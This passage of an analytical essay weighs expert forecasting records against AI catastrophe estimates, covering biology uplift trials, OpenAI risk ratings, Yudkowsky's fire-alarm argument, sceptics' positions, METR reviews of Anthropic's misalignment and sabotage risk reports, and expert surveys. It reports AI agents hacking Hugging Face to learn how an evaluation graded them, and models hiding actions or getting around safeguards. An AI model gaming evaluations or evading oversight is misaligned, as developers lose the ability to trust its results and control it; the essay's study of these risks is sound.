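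A newer trial does little to settle this. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), the AI developer Reflection compared how well novices could plan the reconstruction of a virus using its own model, Beam, and using an existing one, Kimi K3. The trial involved no laboratory work. Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material help, but it also says that the sample was small, with one significant outlier, and that the result was not statistically significant. A trial too small to detect a benefit can't rule one out, so the data can't support Reflection's conclusion. Reflection is in the early stages of running laboratory trials for more capable models.

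### OpenAI's risk levels

The 421 respondents to the AI Digest survey for 2025, whose benchmark forecasts were mostly good, also made forecasts that related more directly to danger. OpenAI rated its models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk, and respondents estimated the chance that each rating would rise by one level during the year. Epoch AI reports the median estimates and the outcomes.

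| Area of risk | Change in question | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Happened |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Happened |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Happened |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Void: OpenAI dropped the category |

Treated as a single forecaster, the median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26 on the three settled questions, about the same as answering 50% each time. This score is poor, but it is weak evidence of poor judgement, because the medians imply about a 12% chance that all three ratings would rise if the events were independent, and a higher chance if the ratings tend to rise together.

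The miss on biology is still notable, because these respondents were not sceptics. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something "extremely bad", such as human extinction. Many explained their low forecast by saying that models would struggle to devise new threats. But under OpenAI's definition, a model could also be rated "high" if it gave enough help for anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create a known type of threat.

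How wrong the forecasters were depends on what the rating means. Epoch AI thinks they underestimated how much models could help non-experts, and that GPT-5.2 seems to have met the standard. But OpenAI assigns the rating itself and can do so as a precaution. When it first applied the "high" safeguards for biology, to ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. The question therefore resolved on OpenAI's judgement that it could no longer rule out the danger, without a demonstration that the danger exists.

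Epoch AI also says the miss is in line with the virology study, in which it says experts drastically underestimated the help from AI. This conflates practical help with a test score, which is what the experts in that study underestimated. When Active Site measured practical help to novices, it was less than the forecasters had expected.

### Accuracy and beliefs about catastrophe

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people forecast both near-term events and catastrophes by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute later compared their accuracy on the 38 settled questions with their estimates of various long-term risks. All the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the comparison gives no reason to favor higher or lower estimates of long-term risk.

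Given this finding, neither sceptics nor people who fear catastrophe can say that their side had the tournament's best short-run forecasters.

It doesn't show that forecasting skill is irrelevant to judging long-run risk. Accuracy on 38 questions is partly luck, and luck hides real relationships. If *R* is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects lasting skill, then roughly

observed correlation = true correlation × √*R*.

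If only a quarter of the variation is due to skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15, about the smallest that a sample of 169 people can distinguish from zero.

A bigger problem is that the settled questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture as well as AI. Optimism about technology made forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology, so an average over all the questions could hide a link between accuracy about AI and beliefs about its risks. The questions about rare disasters that didn't happen also favoured anyone who habitually gives low probabilities. Scoring the AI questions separately would avoid this, but there were only a handful, and they were not independent.

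The survey about the novice trial had a similar result on a single subject. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best gave a median risk of 0.18% for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, compared with 0.3% for the whole group. But their estimates varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 0.01% to 0.725%.

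## What the record implies for scepticism about risk

Since so few forecasts about harm have outcomes yet, people who fear an AI catastrophe often appeal to the longer record on capabilities. Their argument goes like this:

1. Experts have often been confident that AI would not gain some capability, and then it did.
2. Experts who now say that AI poses little danger are relying on the same kind of judgement.
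3. So their reassurance deserves less weight than their expertise would normally give it.

The claim about past experts is true, although nobody knows how often confident dismissals fail, because people mostly remember the failures. The claim about today's sceptics is weaker, since they have very different reasons for their views. The conclusion removes a reason for feeling safe but doesn't provide a reason to expect disaster.

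### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

The best-known version of the argument is Yudkowsky's *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017). Yudkowsky was answering people who thought AI safety work could wait until human-level AI was clearly close. He argued that there would never be a moment when everyone agreed it was close.

The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" refers to a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke drifted into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky thinks people hesitate because they are afraid of looking foolish, and that a fire alarm works by making it socially safe to leave. He expected AI to produce many warning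 signs but no alarm, because somebody could always explain an impressive result away.

Yudkowsky used two examples to show that even the people closest to a breakthrough may not expect it. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and in 1942 he ran the first one. Yudkowsky claims that people say "fifty years" when they can't see how to do something, and that this feels the same whether the breakthrough is fifty years away or two. He doesn't claim that such a forecast means the breakthrough is near.

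A reader's comment under the essay illustrates this with a 20-sided die. Someone who rolls it until a 1 comes up should always expect to need 20 more rolls on average, even just before the roll that succeeds. The 1 will then come sooner than expected, though the person made no mistake. It would be a mistake to rule out a 1 in the next five rolls, since the chance of getting one is about 23%. If AI breakthroughs come like this, a forecast of a long wait that turns out wrong is only weak evidence against the forecaster, but a confident promise that nothing will happen soon is unjustified.

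Some progress can be predicted many years ahead, however. Some programmers foresaw a computer chess champion 15 years in advance, because they could measure how much each increase in speed improved their programs. Yudkowsky thought that people could rarely predict the timing of big developments more than a year or two ahead. His argument is strongest where forecasters have no trend to follow, or where the latest work is secret. People who made forecasts about the Riemann hypothesis in early November 2026 had both problems.

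The essay also describes a conference panel of prominent AI researchers who had mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered: a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them, and a score of 80% or more on Winograd schemas. Yudkowsky took the silence as a sign that the panel's long forecasts were not based on a real model of progress.

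Yudkowsky suspected that the Winograd forecaster was already getting nervous, because a program had soon reached about 70%. But the forecast, which had about a year left when his essay appeared in October 2017, turned out to be right. In May 2019 Kocijan and his colleagues had still reached only 72.5% on the standard set. No robot is known to have passed the dishwasher test in time either. So both of the specific, dated dismissals Yudkowsky got by pressing these experts were apparently right. That is a point in favour of experts, but only when they make claims of this kind. The panel's view that AGI was very far off had no such test.

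### Rutherford and Szilard

The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a similar argument from nuclear physics in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in The Times the next day. By his own account, the speech annoyed him, and while walking in London he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction releases neutrons that trigger more reactions. Russell writes that the problem went from impossible to essentially solved in less than a day, and concludes that it would be rash to bet humanity's future on nobody having the equivalent idea for AI.

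Rutherford was right that bombarding atoms with charged particles uses far more energy than it releases, because very few of the particles hit a nucleus. Szilard's idea depended on neutrons, which have no charge and reach the nucleus much more easily. By the standards used for Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus, Rutherford was right only about the method he had discussed. The historian John Jenkin has also argued that Rutherford was less dismissive in private and advised a senior British official to keep an eye on the subject.

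Szilard removed an objection in principle almost overnight, but a working reactor took nine years. He didn't know which element would sustain a chain reaction, and he spent years on the wrong ones. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann didn't find the evidence that uranium splits until the end of 1938, and the first chain reaction came four years later. AI could move faster, because software doesn't depend on finding the right material. Alpöge's timeline for the Riemann hypothesis ran for about six weeks.

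Fermi, Yudkowsky's example, also looks less mistaken in Szilard's account. He called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", and when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, he said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if it means that people may die of it. The later success of the chain reaction doesn't make ten per cent a bad forecast, and Fermi soon ran experiments to find out. Rabi's reply is a better lesson for AI than Fermi's supposed error, because it applies even if the sceptic is perfectly calibrated.

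Anyone who picks examples from nuclear physics can also find experts who were too optimistic. In 1955 Homi Bhabha, the president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades, but they had not done so by 1975.

Nuclear physicists also made judgements about danger, which are more relevant here. During the Second World War, they worried that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere, did the calculations, and correctly concluded that it would not. In 1954, American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about six megatons. It yielded 15, because a form of lithium that they had assumed would contribute almost nothing turned out to be fuel, and the fallout made islanders and a Japanese fishing crew ill. Experts from much the same community got one estimate of danger right and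 another badly wrong, and nobody could have worked out which was which from their record on whether atomic power was possible.

The analogy is also limited because an AI system can be capable without being dangerous. A nuclear bomb does harm by design, so for Szilard the capability and the danger were almost the same thing.

### Sceptics who think AI is far off

Armstrong and colleagues recommend settling disputes between experts by uncovering the hidden assumptions in each argument. This shows where the experts disagree and whether they have any special knowledge of that point. For risk sceptics, that means asking what would have to be true for their reassurance to be sound.

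In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison works only if dangerous AI is extremely far off. Ng gave no date, so nobody can test the remark against a deadline, but experts have often been wrong when they judged an AI capability to be far off, and that is a good reason to give his remark less weight.

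Russell has two answers to this kind of scepticism that don't depend on the record. The first, which Yudkowsky's essay repeats, is that if astronomers saw an alien spaceship due to land in thirty years, people would start preparing now. A risk being far off is a reason to wait only if nothing useful can be done yet. The second is that companies are spending enormous sums on building more capable AI, whereas nobody is filling Mars with people. Russell thinks a better comparison would be a project to move the human race to Mars with no plan for what to breathe on arrival.

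Yann LeCun is a mixed case. In 2024 he wrote that researchers need at least the hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat before anyone urgently works out how to control AI much smarter than people. This argument again relies on capability being far off, and LeCun's record counts against it, since he had underestimated what models could learn from text alone. His defenders can rightly reply that cats handle the physical world well and robots still don't, but a cyberattack doesn't require that ability.

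LeCun has also argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. In his view, people have that desire because they evolved as social animals, and engineers can give machines other goals. Results in Go, translation or theorem proving do not test this claim, but evidence about how AI systems behave does, and some of that evidence raises problems for his view. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. The agents do not seem to have wanted power for its own sake, but they pursued a goal by means that their developers had not intended.

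### Sceptics who think institutions set the pace

Other sceptics don't doubt that AI will improve quickly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this position in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world, rather than to a new species.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restate the view for a time of much stronger models. They expect capabilities to keep growing fast, but think how quickly society is transformed will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. A new drug, for example, still has to go through clinical trials, however quickly an AI finds it. They also want action now on a wide range of defences, of which they think society's resilience is the most neglected.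 They are sceptical that catastrophe will follow directly from greater capability, but do not dismiss the risk.

A list of failed dismissals is little evidence for or against this position. Forecasts about adoption are more relevant, and many support it. Executives were wrong about driverless cars, and Hinton was wrong about radiologists, partly because they overlooked what has to happen after a machine can do a task. But slow adoption protects people only from harms that require adoption, and a criminal can use a new system without the approval a hospital needs.

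The position also includes one claim about capability. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between tasks that a computer can check and open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote. Like Dreyfus's remarks about the chess programs of 1965, this claim describes the systems of its time, and it could become outdated just as quickly. Kapoor and colleagues seem aware of this, since they plan to repeat the tests regularly with better models.

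Kapoor and Narayanan had already reviewed their own record in September 2026. They admitted that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity, and that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions to control their agents. The second mistake matters more for their position, which depends on institutions doing their job, and no study of chess or Go forecasts would have revealed it. In their defence, they point out that the agents' bad behaviour became public while the agents were still far from able to cause serious harm and were bad at hiding what they did, which is the kind of gradual warning the two had expected.

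### Reassurance from the limits of current models

A narrower reassurance is that current models are too weak to cause a catastrophe, whatever later models may be able to do.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is the most detailed example. It examines misalignment, in which an AI pursues aims its developers did not intend. Its argument begins with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can use covertly. The company had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes.

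In October, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed that part of the report (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm had indeed been low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but Jurkovic and colleagues say its comments changed none of their conclusions.

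This is a careful judgement about particular models at a particular time, very different from Ng's remark, but fast progress still weakens this kind of reassurance. A year earlier, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had already relied partly on the limited capabilities of a much weaker model, Claude Opus 4.

The limits of AI capabilities have also become harder to find. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities, though it thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate weeks-long research projects. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already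 crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Later that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were growing and becoming harder to measure. Anthropic's own list of limitations to its argument includes the possibility that capabilities will change suddenly with scale.

### Alarm can be overconfident too

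If experts are often too sure of themselves, people who are certain of catastrophe should lose credibility too. The researcher Ben Garfinkel made this case in June 2022 in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Yudkowsky was by then close to certain that AI would kill everyone, and Garfinkel thought many readers were giving this estimate too much weight.

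Garfinkel reviewed Yudkowsky's earlier predictions. Around 1999, Yudkowsky expected powerful nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he thought his own small team might build an AI that surpassed people, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he argued that one project could leap far ahead of the rest of the world. Garfinkel thought progress since then had looked more gradual and had depended more on computing power.

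Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he made the worst of these predictions when he was very young and had publicly abandoned them long before 2022. They also complained that Garfinkel had collected his failures and left out his successes, such as taking AI seriously years before most researchers did. Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson is harder to judge. In 2017, Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero's rapid improvement from random play supported his side.

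The point about age is fair for the nanotechnology forecast. The complaint about selection is also fair, but it applies equally to Yudkowsky's essay, which uses Wright and Fermi because their mistakes are famous. Garfinkel's argument is partly right, since a mixed record is a good reason not to adopt one person's near-certainty, but it doesn't show that the risk is low. Forecasts about AI and biology have also been wrong in both directions.

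In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of almost any design would tend to acquire resources and protect themselves. Armstrong and colleagues judged his predictions much better as a warning of what could happen than as a statement of what would. The same correction, applied to a confident dismissal, would weaken "AI will never do this" to "AI might never do this".

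### The chance that an argument is wrong

Correcting for overconfidence therefore pulls extreme estimates in from both ends, but it doesn't move them all by the same amount. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to calculate the effect. When an expert argues that a catastrophe has a certain probability, that figure assumes that the argument is sound. The overall probability is

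P = P(harm if sound) × P(sound) + P(harm if unsound) × P(unsound).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The reader's overall probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

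The same calculation works for AI. Suppose a sceptic argues that the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%. Someone who knows the record gives a 10% chance that the argument is unsound, and thinks that in that case the risk would be 5%. The result is

0.1% × 0.9 + 5% × 0.1 = 0.59%.

That is almost six times the sceptic's figure, and about 85% of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. These inputs are only illustrative, so it helps to vary them.

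| Harm if the argument is sound | Harm if it is unsound | Chance that it is unsound | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 10% | 0.59% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 50% | 2.55% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 0.19% |
| 0.1% | 20% | 10% | 2.09% |
| 10% | 5% | 10% | 9.5% |
| 95% | 5% | 10% | 86% |
| 95% | 5% | 50% | 50% |

The possibility of error most weakens a flat claim that the risk is zero, because almost any chance that the argument is wrong exceeds the claimed risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme example from physics, in which one physicist put the probability that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance of a mistake in the reasoning is far greater than that. Allowing for mistakes barely changes an estimate of 10%, but someone who is 95% sure of catastrophe must lower that estimate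 substantially if the argument has an even chance of being wrong.

The overall risk always lies between the two figures for harm. The record of failed dismissals is evidence about only one input, the chance that the sceptic's argument is unsound. Even if the record were so bad that everyone ignored the argument, the risk in the main example would rise only to 5%. That 5% has to be estimated from other evidence, such as how AI systems behave or how well defences work. Ord and colleagues admit that this input is usually the hardest to estimate. Two people who agree entirely about the record, but who put the chance of harm at 1% and 20% if the argument is unsound, get overall risks that differ by a factor of eleven.

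Ord and colleagues estimate the chance that an argument is flawed by starting with how often journals retract scientific papers. One estimate, corrected for uneven scrutiny, puts the retraction rate between 0.1% and 1%. They treat such rates as a minimum because many flawed papers are never retracted. They then divide possible errors into those in the background theory, those in the model that applies it to the case, and those in the calculations. Most arguments that AI is safe have no explicit model or calculation to check, so giving them a 10% chance of a serious flaw is not harsh.

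They also explain that a separate argument for the same conclusion reduces the problem, because both would have to fail. If two independent arguments each support the 0.1% figure and each has a 10% chance of being unsound, both fail only 1% of the time, and the overall risk falls from 0.59% to about 0.15%. This is why it matters that METR relied mainly on limited capabilities, when strong safeguards would have provided a second argument. The two would not be fully independent, however, since a model that is more capable than its developers think may also be better at getting around their safeguards.

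People sometimes object that this reasoning would let anyone demand action by inventing a terrible enough disaster, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are very far from tiny. It also points out that the engineers who warned NASA before the space shuttle Challenger exploded had no large statistical trials to draw on either, and that imprecise expert judgements are often all anyone has. This is a good answer to the objection about tiny probabilities, but it relies on experts' estimates, which vary widely.

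### What experts now say about catastrophe

The newest large set of risk estimates comes from the LEAP panel, surveyed between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Panellists estimated the chance that AI would cause one if progress up to 2030 was slow, and if it was rapid. The table shows the experts' medians.

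| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

These figures give a rough idea of how much the record on capabilities should affect estimates of risk. A forecaster who accepts both estimates for 2100, ignores everything between the two scenarios, and gives rapid progress a 20% chance would put the overall risk at 3.6%. If the record persuaded them to raise that chance to 60%, the overall risk would rise to 6.8%. That is a large change, but the total can never exceed 10%, the estimated risk under rapid progress, because the record is evidence about the speed of progress and not about the danger within each scenario.

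Older surveys also show a wide spread of risk estimates. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, domain experts gave a median 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Superforecasters gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Specialists in AI gave it a 3% chance of causing extinction, and superforecasters gave it 0.38%. Short-run accuracy in the tournament had almost no relation to views on long-run risk, so the accuracy scores so far don't show which group to believe. In Grace's 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome was 5% on most versions of the question. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, put the chance at 10% or more.

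None of these groups is a random sample of experts. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The answer format also affects estimates. When the institute asked members of the public for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. One of its employees expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, who are more used to such questions, but nobody had tested that when the results were published.

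Opinion outside the surveys is at least as divided. In a post marking one year since the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and sharing its title, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) still defend the book's warning that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that a number of researchers and industry leaders now think the risk of losing control of AI is urgent enough to justify slowing development soon. Cotra also calls the science of that risk "nascent" and says there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control.

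Neither people who doubt that AI is dangerous nor people who are sure of disaster can claim to speak for experts in general. Many experts expect both serious harm and large benefits. In the spring of 2026, 57.5% of LEAP's experts told the Forecasting Research Institute that AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be somewhat or very positive. A few weeks later, the panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters gave a 70% chance, and the public 35%.

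That forecast can be checked much sooner than the ones about 2100. Experts and superforecasters both thought that, if such an event happens by 2050, there is an even chance it will happen by 2035. For the median expert, that implies a probability of about 31% within nine years.
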